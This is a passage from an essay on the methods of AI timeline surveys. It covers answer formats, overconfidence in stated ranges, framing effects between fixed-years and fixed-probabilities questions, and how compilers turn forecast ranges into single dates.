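Emerj calls 2036 to 2060 the "number one response" and concludes that researchers expect the singularity roughly within the next four to five decades. If the head counts are right, that band beat "likely never" by one person. It also had the advantage of covering 25 years. The band ending in 2035 covered at most 19 years, since Emerj compares its results with a survey from 2016, yet it drew more answers per year than the winning band. Different boundaries could therefore have changed which band came first, even with the same researchers.

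The median doesn't support the conclusion either. If "likely never" counts as later than any date, the median, the 15th of 29 answers, falls between 2061 and 2100. Without the six people who gave that answer, it falls between 2036 and 2060. This is the same ambiguity as in the LessWrong case, but here the analyst decides how to treat "never" after the answers are in.

"Likely never" is a better option than a blank for a respondent who gives the singularity a 45% chance. But it records none of that respondent's dates, and it groups them with people who think the whole idea is nonsense.

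Picking a band also doesn't show how confident a respondent is. The imaginary respondent would pick the 2030s from a list of decades while thinking the event will probably happen later. Emerj nevertheless describes 24% of its participants as "confident" that the singularity would occur between 2036 and 2060. It compares them with Müller and Bostrom's respondents, half of whom, it writes, gave a 90% likelihood that AGI wouldn't come until after 2075. The median respondent in that survey actually gave a 90% chance of human-level AI *by* 2075. The same survey's 50% date of 2040 lies inside Emerj's most popular band, so the disagreement Emerj describes comes largely from misreading a 90% date.

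The Effective Altruism Forum polls used much finer steps. Readers chose one of 21 positions: every year from 2026 to 2030, then 2032, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2070, 2080, 2100, 2125, 2150, 2200, 2300, "later" and "never". The middle position is 2050. The ten positions before it cover 24 years, and the eight dated positions after it cover 250.

This uneven spacing is useful because nineteen equally spaced dates from 2026 to 2300 would be about 15 years apart, and a reader who expected AGI in 2033 would have to choose between 2026 and 2041. But respondents may take the middle of a scale to be the ordinary opinion, or assume that the poll's author put many options where sensible answers lie. On this scale, the midpoint would pull answers towards 2050 and the crowded early years would pull them towards the next decade.

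The median answers were 2035 for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts, 2038.5 for the singularity, and 2035 for the year when the world gets "crazy". All three are well to the left of the scale's midpoint, 2050, so most readers can't have been drawn to it. The survey can't show whether the crowded early years drew them, because everyone saw the same scale.

The steps also blur small differences. No reader could choose 2038.5, for example, because the options jumped from 2037 to 2040. The medians for expert-level AI and "crazy" tie on this scale, but the poll's author estimated that a continuous scale would have put expert-level AI at about 2034, about a year before "crazy". When the author compared each reader's own answers, "crazy" came about three years after expert-level AI.

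Some readers couldn't use the scale. One put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at far below 0.01% but had no idea how to name a median year. This reader drew random numbers for the length of the wait, got 2158 and then 2083, and saw no reason to prefer either. A poll that only accepts a median year can't record this reader's definite and unusual opinion about the next decade. Another reader thought 25 years was about right, "but with huge uncertainty", and the poll recorded only the 25 years.

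The forum's polling software made things worse by labelling a vote for 2029 as "70% 2026", and readers had to write in the comments which year they meant and for which event. Anyone using a slider for dates should first test it on a few people and make sure it shows the chosen year.

### How often stated ranges contain the truth

Psychologists usually test people's 80% or 90% ranges on questions with known answers, and find that the ranges contain the truth much too rarely. According to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv's *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. In the experiment in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, 90% ranges contained the true value an average of 30% to 35% of the time in every condition. Most of these experiments use general knowledge questions, but *Aggregating multiple probability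 intervals to improve calibration* cites several studies that found the same overconfidence in forecasts of real quantities.

Experts' ranges don't reliably contain the true answer more often than novices' ranges do. McKenzie and his co-authors asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on only one subject. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which should have made them contain it more often, but they were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. The ranges AI researchers give for the dates of AI milestones could well follow the same pattern.

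The way a survey asks for a range can greatly affect how overconfident the answers are. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as their knowledge justified, and that overconfidence varied greatly with the method. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), they asked some people for a single 80% range and others for two separate bounds, a number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high. Both methods should give ranges with an 80% chance of containing the true answer, but people who gave a single range were more overconfident. An essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern cites a similar comparison, in which 39% of single ranges and 57% of ranges built from separate bounds contained the true answer. Soll and Klayman's explanation is that thinking about each bound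 separately makes people search their memory twice, and the second search turns up evidence that the first one missed.

People do better still when someone else supplies the range. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003), 20 students produced ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 each at 50%, 75% and 100% confidence. Another 20 students saw those ranges and judged how likely each was to contain the true figure. The judges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, considerably less than the students who had produced the ranges. When the judges then produced their own ranges, they were just as overconfident as the first group. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two more experiments in which judging given ranges almost eliminated overconfidence.

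Their explanation is that people estimate from the few examples they remember, which doesn't require any wishful thinking. To give a 50% range for Burma's population, a student recalls perhaps four other Asian countries and takes the middle half of their populations. This range is too narrow because a handful of countries is usually less spread out than the whole continent. Such ranges would contain only 39% of the true values on average even if they were centred correctly, and they are usually off-centre, which reduces the figure to 34%. A student asked how likely the population is to fall within a given range instead uses the proportion of recalled countries that fall inside it. These probabilities are more accurate than the ranges because a proportion from a small sample is roughly right on average.

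AI surveys might get less overconfident answers by asking respondents for a probability for every band of years on a list. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) tested this method in three experiments and found that it significantly reduced overconfidence. In an experiment from Haran's dissertation, where the same people used all the methods, ranges calculated from these probabilities contained the truth more often than either 90% ranges or separate 5% and 95% bounds.

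Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that a list of bands can widen the range calculated from people's answers without making them less sure. People who see eight bands may put a few percent in each, even those they consider impossible, because the form seems to require it. So Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one study, people predicted how many points an American football team would score, then filled in probabilities for eight bands, gave a 90% range, or did neither. All of them then decided whether to bet a small bonus on their prediction being within five points. Across ten studies, filling in the bands sometimes had no effect and usually made people more confident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

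These findings are compatible because the method can produce ranges that contain the truth more often even though the people who use it feel surer than before. It can help surveys that need usable probabilities, but the probabilities at the far ends may depend heavily on the layout. If the list has a band for 2200 to 2300, some respondents will probably give it some weight just because it's there.

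Hu and Simmons also found almost no relation between the width of people's 90% ranges and their willingness to bet on their predictions (a correlation of −0.05). People's confidence ratings predicted their bets considerably better. Narrower ranges are therefore an unreliable sign that one group of AI forecasters is more certain than another.

The band method does not remove overconfidence either. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked 594 people to spread probabilities over bands for everyday quantities, such as the commuting time of a random worker in a given city. Participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. Those who were told the true median placed their probabilities more accurately, but spread them no less widely than those who had to guess it. Participants had a fair idea of how much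 commuting times vary, but made no extra allowance for their own ignorance. Most of the uncertainty about AI dates comes from ignorance, so this failing could matter more for them than for commuting times.

The psychologist Jon Baron, whose reply appears in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical fix for these ranges will work consistently, because the problem is psychological. One such fix would stretch every range by a fixed factor, such as 2.5 if ranges are 40% as wide as they should be. The spread of hit rates supports Baron, because a factor that suits single ranges would overcorrect separate bounds. Nobody knows which factor suits forecasts of when a technology that has never existed will arrive.

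Mandelkern's essay, however, argues that psychologists have overstated the case that people are overconfident, partly because methods that should give the same result don't. The LessWrong census fits this view. Respondents guessed the year Newton published the *Principia* and then gave their chance of being right. Their average estimate was 34%, and 42% were right. This is only one question, and an easier one might have produced a different result, but people who would give poor ranges can apparently judge a single answer quite sensibly.

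### Which form to use

A single year is fine for a quick poll or continuing an old series if the question asks for the year by which the event is 50% likely to have happened and explains how to treat "never". A separate question about whether the event will ever happen takes respondents a few seconds and prevents the worst misreadings. An analyst who has both answers from the same person can calculate the unconditional date or report that the person doesn't have one.

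Bands suit surveys of the public, because many people would skip a question that asked for an exact year or a probability. They work well for separating people who expect the event within 20 years from those who expect it next century or never. Bands should be narrow where most answers will fall and extend well past the expected median, so that the median doesn't land in an open-ended band, as happened at AI@50. The survey's report should give the number of people in every band, including "never", so that readers can regroup the answers.

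Free ranges are better suited to interviews, where the interviewer can ask what would have to happen for the event to fall outside them. In a questionnaire, it is better to ask separately for the year by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened and the year by which it has a 90% chance, as the 2011 conference survey did. Its respondents were probably still overconfident, so the 122 years between their median 10% and 90% dates are best read as a minimum.

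## Asking for probabilities by given years or years for given probabilities

A survey can ask for the years by which an event has a given chance of happening, such as 10% or 90%, or it can ask for the probability that the event happens by given years. ESPAI randomly assigns half of its respondents to each format, and in 2023 the choice of format changed the 50% date for HLMI by 17 years.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give the wording of both formats from their 2019 survey, which they modelled on ESPAI's first round in 2016. People in the *fixed-years* format answered "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?" and then the same question for 20 and 50 years. People in the *fixed-probabilities* format answered "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?" and then the same question for 50% and 90%. ESPAI's 2023 round used the same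 three probabilities and usually the same three years. Accounts of the years used in the 2016 round differ. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, give them as 10, 25 and 50, while Zhang and colleagues give 10, 20 and 40 for the HLMI question.

### Two ways to read one curve

Imagine a respondent whose cumulative curve for HLMI passes through these points:

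| Years from now | Chance that HLMI exists by then |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 100 | 90% |

This person answers 25%, 50% and 75% in the fixed-years format, and 6, 20 and 100 years in the fixed-probabilities format. Both sets of answers lie on the same curve, so Grace and colleagues describe the formats as logically equivalent, except that they sample different points on it. If two random halves of a sample, each given a different format, produce clearly different curves, many of the respondents can't have been reading their answers off a settled curve, and the gap is a framing effect in the strict sense.

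The two formats are not fully equivalent. Someone who gives HLMI only a 40% chance of ever arriving can answer every fixed-years question but cannot name a year for 50% or 90%. The curve an analyst fits to a person's answers can also depend slightly on which three points the survey asks for, even if that person is perfectly consistent. Comparing the raw answers avoids this curve-fitting problem.

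### The gap among AI researchers

ESPAI's first round, in 2016, had 352 respondents. Grace and colleagues saw format effects in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that the fixed-years format gave later dates, both among the researchers and among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The fixed-years format also gave slightly flatter curves, meaning that the chances rose more slowly with time. AI Impacts calls the evidence modest.

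Two regressions that control for traits such as region and seniority estimate the size of the effect. In 2016, people in the fixed-probabilities format gave waits for a 50% chance of HLMI that were about 29% shorter. The difference by region was far larger, with researchers whose first degrees were from North America giving waits nearly three times as long as those whose first degrees were from Asia. For 2019, Zhang and colleagues write that the fixed-probabilities waits were 57% shorter. But their coefficient is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which means that the waits were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They also warn that none of their regression results would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

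| Survey | Respondents | Wait for a 50% chance in the fixed-probabilities format, compared with fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 29% shorter |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 | 43% shorter |
| ESPAI 2023 | 1,714 | 50% shorter (17 years against 34) |

The rise from 29% to 50% probably doesn't mean much. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 1% to 49% for 2016 and 17% to 61% for 2019, and the 2023 figure compares pooled curves instead of individuals. The 2019 survey also used an easier definition of HLMI, which required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The direction is the same across the surveys, and Grace and colleagues also report it for ESPAI's 2022 round.

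The two formats gave different answers in a comparison that required no curve-fitting, so the fitting can't have caused the difference. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked people who had answered ESPAI in 2016 about HLMI again, using the original definition, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers in the same format. The 27 who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI a median of 40 years away. The 22 who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at a median of 10%. Both groups are very small, and people who agree to a second survey may be unusual.

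The answers of the same 49 people show that the format can also affect whether researchers appear to be changing their minds. Their pooled date moved from 2062 in the first survey to 2076 in the second, which suggests growing scepticism, but only the fixed-years group's answers moved that way. That group's median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median wait for a 50% chance went from 47 years to 40, so the date moved slightly earlier. The change was statistically significant in the fixed-years group (p = 0.03) but not in the fixed-probabilities group (p = 0.86).

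By 2023 the samples were large enough that the gap between the two formats was unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues give the formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate, and the headline date of 2047 for HLMI depends on that decision. The fixed-probabilities answers alone would have given 2040, and the fixed-years answers 2057. The fall in the forecast since 2022 doesn't depend on the weighting, because even the fixed-years answers put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined a year earlier.

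Müller and Bostrom's survey, like most early surveys that asked for probabilities, used only fixed probabilities. Its dates are best compared with those from the fixed-probabilities half of ESPAI. Comparing them with ESPAI's combined date makes ESPAI's respondents look more cautious than they were.

### Machines with subjective experience

A later survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), used both formats. In May 2024, it asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. A random part of each group gave the chance that such a system existed in 2024 and would exist in 2034 and 2100. The rest gave the years in which they thought that chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

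Respondents gave their own views. When asked for probabilities by given years, the researchers' median answers were 1%, 25% and 70%, and the public's were 5%, 30% and 60%. When asked for years for given probabilities, both groups had median answers of 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. For a 90% chance, the median was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public.

To compare the formats, the team fitted a curve to each person's answers, which worked for 1,114 people, and tested whether the 50% dates differed. They found no significant difference (p = 0.88). It would be easy to conclude that the framing effect had disappeared, but the average curves for the two formats don't look alike:

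| Year | Average chance by then, fixed years | Average chance by then, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 4% |
| 2034 | 38% | 28% |
| 2040 | 44% | 41% |
| 2050 | 50% | 53% |
| 2100 | 65% | 77% |
| 2200 | 73% | 88% |

The fixed-years curve starts higher than the fixed-probabilities curve, rises more slowly and ends lower. The two cross in the 2040s, close to the 50% mark, so the test compared the formats at almost the only place where they agree. The fixed-probabilities curve reaches 75% in the early 2090s, while the fixed-years curve is still below that in 2200. The flatter curve that AI Impacts noticed in 2016 therefore appeared again in 2024, but the later 50% date did not.

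Part of the difference at the late end comes from a flaw in the questionnaire. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in the fixed-probabilities format had to type a year and couldn't answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. Answers to another question suggest that the problem was serious. All respondents also estimated the chance that AI would never have subjective experience, and the average was 29% among researchers and 37% among the public. This leaves at most 71% and 63% for all future years. The fixed-probabilities curves already exceed these limits by 2100, at 77% and 78%, while the fixed-years answers for 2100 averaged 61% and 58%, within the limits.

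A quarter of the researchers put the chance of "never" at 50% or more, and a quarter of the public put it at 70% or more. None of these people could truthfully name a year by which the event had a 90% chance of happening, and most could not name one for 50% either. Those who got the fixed-probabilities format presumably entered a distant year or answered as if the event were certain to happen.

The survey is also an imperfect test because people in the fixed-probabilities format had already seen the years that the other format used. Before the random split, everyone said when AI would probably have each of eight mental capacities, including subjective experience, choosing from 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". Some people may have reused one of those years. In both groups, the lower quartile of the 50% dates was exactly 2034, although people who type a year freely tend to choose rounder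 ones such as 2030 or 2035. But 2034 is also ten years after the survey, so this is a hint at most.

### What people thought others would say

Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents for metapredictions, which were guesses of the median answer that AI researchers and the US public would give to the middle question in the respondent's own format. The format strongly affected these guesses too, but they don't belong in the comparison above because they measure beliefs about other people.

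Researchers given the fixed-years format guessed that the typical researcher would put the chance by 2034 at 50%, but the actual median was 25%. Another set, given the fixed-probabilities format, correctly guessed that the typical researcher's 50% date would be about 2050. Taken literally, the fixed-years guesses put the 50% date about 16 years earlier, whereas with HLMI the fixed-years format produced the later date.

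The team says it can't tell whether the format or something about guessing other people's views is responsible. A likely reason is that many people write "50%" when they have no idea, which produces an early date if the question names a year only ten years away. People who are given a blank box for a year have no equally easy way to express ignorance.

### Why the formats might give different answers

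Nobody has established what causes the gap in AI surveys, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question to future research. The data provide some evidence for or against certain explanations.

The years listed in a question may influence the answers. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that these dates span the sensible range, and give them a low, a middling and a high probability. The 50% point then falls between 20 and 50 years, as it did in 2023. For very distant events, though, this effect should make answers earlier. In 2016 the median wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was 100 years, so a list ending at 50 years or sooner should have led to earlier dates in the fixed-years format. But AI Impacts found that this format generally produced later dates for the AI events in the survey, and its chart of the flatter curves includes the automation of all occupations.

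A change in the 2019 survey suggests that the years offered affect forecasts, though it wasn't designed as a test. For narrower milestones, such as writing a bestseller, the 2016 survey had offered 10, 20 and 50 years, and Zhang and colleagues shortened these to 1, 5 and 10. The new forecasts were earlier for 13 of 18 milestones, and almost 25 years earlier for the bestseller. Zhang and colleagues argue that an earlier date must reflect a change in beliefs, because the new wording (a milestone "achieved and made public") was harder to satisfy than the old one (a milestone that was feasible). They overlook the shorter list of years, which could have pulled half of the answers forward by itself. Among the returning respondents who supplied years for fixed probabilities, and so saw no such change, the milestone dates moved later. But the harder wording could explain that, and the great improvement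 in language models between the surveys could explain some of the earlier forecasts. Showing some of a fixed-years group 5, 10 and 20 years and the others 20, 50 and 100 would establish whether the choice of years affects the answers.

A reluctance to give extreme probabilities would explain the flatter curves. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 20%, 60% and 90% chance of happening within 10, 20 and 50 years, but out of caution moves each answer a third of the way towards 50%, giving 30%, 57% and 77%. The curve is flatter, but if straight lines join the points, it still crosses 50% after 17.5 years, as before. Such caution therefore fits the subjective-experience survey, where the curves differ and the medians agree, but it can't by itself explain ESPAI's later dates.

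That would require people to understate their probabilities. If the same person cuts every answer by a third, to 13%, 40% and 60%, the 50% point moves from 17.5 years to 35. This is almost exactly the 2023 gap, so a moderate bias in probabilities is enough to double a date. This explanation also better fits the returning respondents in 2019, whose median fixed-years answers of 1%, 4% and 10% show no reluctance to give low numbers.

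People perhaps give later forecasts when given a year than when given a probability because the two questions prompt different reasoning. Asked "How likely is it in 20 years?", they may doubt that the world could change so much by then. Asked "How many years until a 50% chance?", they may more or less assume that it will arrive, then list the remaining steps and add up the time. AI Impacts notes in its catalogue of surveys that people tend to be too optimistic about how long their own projects will take, and AI researchers are making a similar estimate when they forecast how long AI research will take.

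Calendar dates might also affect the answers. The researcher surveys that found later dates with the fixed-years format asked about HLMI in numbers of years from the present, while the subjective-experience survey used calendar years in both formats and found no difference in the medians. "2043" may bring a particular moment to mind, such as a child's graduation, in a way that "20 years" does not. But the surveys also differed in their topic and the dates they showed, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that calendar dates matter.

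Only one explanation has direct experimental support, and the experiments weren't about AI. Hansson, Juslin and Winman found that people were less overconfident when they judged ranges they were given than when they produced their own. The fixed-probabilities format asks people to produce values, and the fixed-years format asks them to judge given values. If the finding applies to AI forecasts, fixed-probabilities curves should be too steep, which is consistent with the flatter fixed-years curves in 2016 and 2024. The finding doesn't obviously predict a later median, so the 17-year gap probably has a second cause, such as the downward shading.

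### Asking how far the field has come

The economist Robin Hanson asked about past progress instead of future dates or probabilities. From about 2012, he informally asked around ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. According to AI Impacts, about half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. Excluding subfields that had already passed human level, all but one of the answers were below 10%.

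If a field covers 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years and keeps up that pace, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.10 = 200 years. At 5%, it takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years. Counting from the start of the 20 years, in about 1992, human-level ability would arrive between 2192 and 2392. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who answered around the end of those 20 years, gave a median date of 2040.

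The sum treats the field as having started from nothing 20 years earlier. If it had already covered 30% of the distance by then, a field moving at 10% per 20 years would have only 60% left at the time of the question, and would finish in another 120 years. The assumption of constant pace matters even more:

| Change in pace from one 20-year period to the next | Total time if the first period covers 10% | Total time if it covers 5% |
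|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 400 years |
| 1.5 times as fast | 87 years | 118 years |
| Twice as fast | 68 years | 86 years |
| Half as fast | Never | Never |

If the pace of progress doubles every period, the two answers give dates only 18 years apart, and the 10% answer implies human-level ability in about 2060. If the pace halves every period, the field never gets more than a fifth of the way there. The resulting date therefore depends almost entirely on how the pace changes, which Hanson's main question didn't ask about.

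He did ask about acceleration separately, and only one of the six experts who answered had seen any. That supports the constant pace, but six is a small sample, and ESPAI's respondents disagreed. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016, 67% said machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 10% said the opposite. Their median career length was six years, so most of them were describing the recent boom in machine learning and had no experience of the slower decades before it.

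The same difference in memory may explain why ESPAI's own version of the question, which covers only the time since the respondent joined the field, implied a median of 19 more years in 2023. Someone who joined five years ago and thinks the field has made a fifth of the necessary progress since then would estimate 25 years in total, while an expert who looks back over 20 mostly slow years would estimate centuries.

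AI Impacts describes Hanson's approach as an *outside view*, which extrapolates from a past record, in contrast to the *inside view* of someone who pictures the future directly. It raised the possibility that outside views produce later dates in general, but treated ESPAI's 2016 results as some evidence against this because they didn't seem to show such long waits. The 2023 result adds to that evidence. An outside view can give a date earlier than the direct forecasts or centuries later, depending on which stretch of the past people use. Researchers know their field's past much better than its future, but "a tenth of the way to human level" has no agreed unit, so two experts who saw the same progress could report different shares.

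## Turning a range of years into one number

AI forecasts from different sources come as single years, ranges and probabilities. To plot them on one chart or average them, the compiler has to turn each forecast into one date.

In 2023 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that digital intelligence would overtake ours in "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". *AGI/Singularity*, Dilmegani's compilation for AIMultiple, lists this forecast alongside single years such as Ray Kurzweil's 2045. Counted from 2023, Hinton's range runs from 2028 to 2043. A compiler could record the earliest date, the latest date or the midpoint, which is 2035 after rounding down, or keep both ends and draw a bar. Only the midpoint is meant as a central estimate, which is what most people who give a single year seem to have in mind. Recording the earliest date would make Hinton's forecast look earlier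 than that of someone who held the same view but gave its median.

The compilation treats similar statements differently. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said "within five years", which the list records as 2029, the last year in that range. For the investor Masayoshi Son's "2-3 years", it keeps both years, 2027 or 2028. The chart's method note describes how forecasts are averaged but gives no rule for ranges.

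Keeping both ends of each range lets a compiler check how much the rule for choosing a single date matters. Whichever date the compiler picks inside each range, the list's median falls between the median using the earliest dates and the median using the latest. Dilmegani lists 14 prominent entrepreneurs and researchers, four of whom gave ranges in their most recent forecasts. The median of the 14 is 2028 with the earliest dates and 2029.5 with the latest, so the treatment of ranges can't move it by more than a year and a half, though the 14 don't all mean the same thing by AGI.

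### Armstrong and Sotala's rules

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, worked from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had commissioned the database. Stuart Armstrong went through the 95 and reduced each to a single "median" date:

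| What the source gave | What Armstrong recorded |
|---|---|
| A range | The midpoint, rounded down |
| A year with a 50% likelihood | That year |
| A collection of expert opinions | The median expert's prediction |
| Only a date for partial AI or for superintelligent AI | That date, without adjustment |

Armstrong left predictions of subhuman and superhuman AI unadjusted because the list had roughly as many of one as of the other, and few of either. That helps with averages, though any individual entry could still be decades off.

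The rules don't settle how to treat common phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century", which could mean either a range or a deadline. Armstrong used his judgment after reading extracts from the sources. If someone said "during this century" in 2012, reading it as a deadline gives 2100, while reading it as a range gives a midpoint of 2056.

The midpoint rule could also affect one of the paper's main findings, that predictions tend to fall 15 to 25 years ahead. If the compiler reads "within forty years" as a range, the rule turns it into 20 years, so it can move distant deadlines into that period. Armstrong's 2016 analysis suggests that the rule isn't the whole explanation. He redrew the chart using dates that AI Impacts had extracted without midpoints, and 36% of the predictions were still 10 to 25 years ahead. But this window is wider than the original, so the comparison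 can't show whether the cluster shrank.

In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong released two versions of the database, one without the converted dates, so readers could produce their own without seeing the originals. Armstrong asked them to set their criteria in advance and to publish their results whether or not they agreed with the original dates. This check is useful even when the rules are written down, because two careful people can follow the same rules and still disagree about which date to assign to "within thirty years".

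### Two dates instead of one

AI Impacts edited the same database and replaced the midpoint with a different rule. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the edited version, which has 65 predictions. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions. For each statement, it recorded the latest year at which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist, the earliest year at which it implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, or both. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, and "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first.

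AI Impacts notes that under the midpoint rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can be recorded 50 years apart, although people who say these things probably don't disagree by that much. It also acknowledges a different weakness in its own rule. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as thinking it more likely than not from 3000, and someone who was asked only about 2060 and said yes is recorded at 2060. Both may expect AI much sooner, so the "more likely than not" dates are upper limits and make forecasters look more cautious than they are.

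| | Midpoint rule, original data | Midpoint rule, revised data | Less likely than not until | More likely than not from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2033 | 2037 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

The edits to the data did not change the median, but the new rule moved it by three to seven years. The mean moved by 21 years, but AI Impacts calls these means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme predictions dominate them. For example, recording one prediction as 3000 instead of as a midpoint near 2500 would raise the mean of 65 predictions by more than seven years.

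### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise in AI added nothing to a forecast. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one of its eight possible entries was "expert authority". The analysis had apparently taken that entry to mean that the person was an expert. The entry appeared on 62 of the 95 predictions and not on the other 33, which exactly matched the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that this was a mistake.

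The two groups in the comparison were therefore mixed up. Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec were in both because they had explained their reasoning on some occasions but not others. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were among the non-experts, and a magazine journalist was among the experts.

The error concerned who had made each prediction and did not affect the dates or how ranges were converted into them. Grace didn't have time to classify everyone properly and repeat the analysis, but the predictions differ clearly between groups in AI Impacts' rougher classification. Among predictions since 2000, the median "more likely than not" date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, although the last two groups had only six people each. The main clue to the error was that the public spreadsheet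 had no column for expertise, so nobody outside the project could have found the error if Armstrong and Sotala had published only their charts.

### The ordinary and the geometric midpoint

Suppose someone asked in 2026 gives the range 2030 to 2100, which is 4 to 74 years away. The ordinary midpoint is 2065. The *geometric midpoint* is found by multiplying the two waits and taking the square root. Here √(4 × 74) is about 17 years, which gives 2043. That is 22 years earlier than the ordinary midpoint.

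Either date could be the person's median, depending on the shape of their uncertainty. Both calculations assume that the person left equal probability outside each end of the range. The ordinary midpoint is the median if the uncertainty is symmetrical in years, so that the event is as likely to come 20 years before the middle date as 20 years after it. Flat distributions and normal distributions (bell curves) are both symmetrical in this way. Guesstimate's *Input Types*, the manual for a tool that calculates with uncertain numbers, recommends the normal distribution when values near the centre of a range are more likely than values near its edges.

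The geometric midpoint is right if the uncertainty is symmetrical in ratios, meaning the wait is as likely to be half of 17 years as double it. This is true of the *lognormal* distribution, which rises quickly and then has a long tail of late dates. Vivarium's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide to building health simulations, treats a published estimate close to the geometric midpoint of its interval as a good sign that the lognormal fits.

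Some forecasters think in ratios. The mathematician I. J. Good, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. The geometric midpoint of that range is Good's original 20 years, while the ordinary midpoint is nearly 22.

Real surveys offer a rough test of the two rules. Seven groups in AI Impacts' catalogue gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, including the AI and AGI researchers in a series of interviews by Kruel. If we hide each group's 50% date and try to recover it from the other two, rounding down throughout, we get this:

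| Group | 10% and 90% dates | Ordinary midpoint | Geometric midpoint | Actual 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 2020, 2075 | 2047 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 2028, 2150 | 2089 | 2059 | 2050 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 2025, 2070 | 2047 | 2039 | 2035 |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conferences, 2012 | 2022, 2065 | 2043 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, philosophy conference, 2012 | 2023, 2080 | 2051 | 2039 | 2048 |
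| Müller and Bostrom, Greek association, 2013 | 2020, 2093 | 2056 | 2036 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors, 2013 | 2022, 2075 | 2048 | 2036 | 2040 |

The geometric midpoint is closer in four cases and the ordinary midpoint in three, so neither is clearly more accurate. But the ordinary midpoint is always too late, by between 3 and 39 years, while the geometric midpoint is sometimes too early and sometimes too late. A chart that mixes ordinary midpoints with other people's medians will therefore tend to make those who gave ranges look more sceptical than they are. These dates are medians across each group, and the pattern might differ for individuals' answers.

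The geometric midpoint has practical problems too. The compiler has to know when the person gave the answer, because the same range of 2030 to 2100, given in 2010, would have a geometric midpoint of 2052. The geometric midpoint is also very sensitive to the early end of the range. If the person in 2026 had said 2027 instead of 2030, the ordinary midpoint would be a year and a half earlier and the geometric one about nine years earlier. For a range that starts immediately, such as "between now and 2100", the shortest wait is zero, so the geometric midpoint is today.

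I expect most compilations would serve readers better by showing the results under both rules than by arguing over which is correct.

 

### What any midpoint hides

The ranges 2040 to 2050 and 2030 to 2060 have the same midpoint, 2045. Someone who answers 2040 to 2050 thinks the event almost certainly won't happen before 2040, while someone who answers 2030 to 2060 and spreads their probability evenly across the range gives it a one in three chance by then. If half the survey respondents gave each range, a chart of midpoints would show everyone agreeing on 2045.

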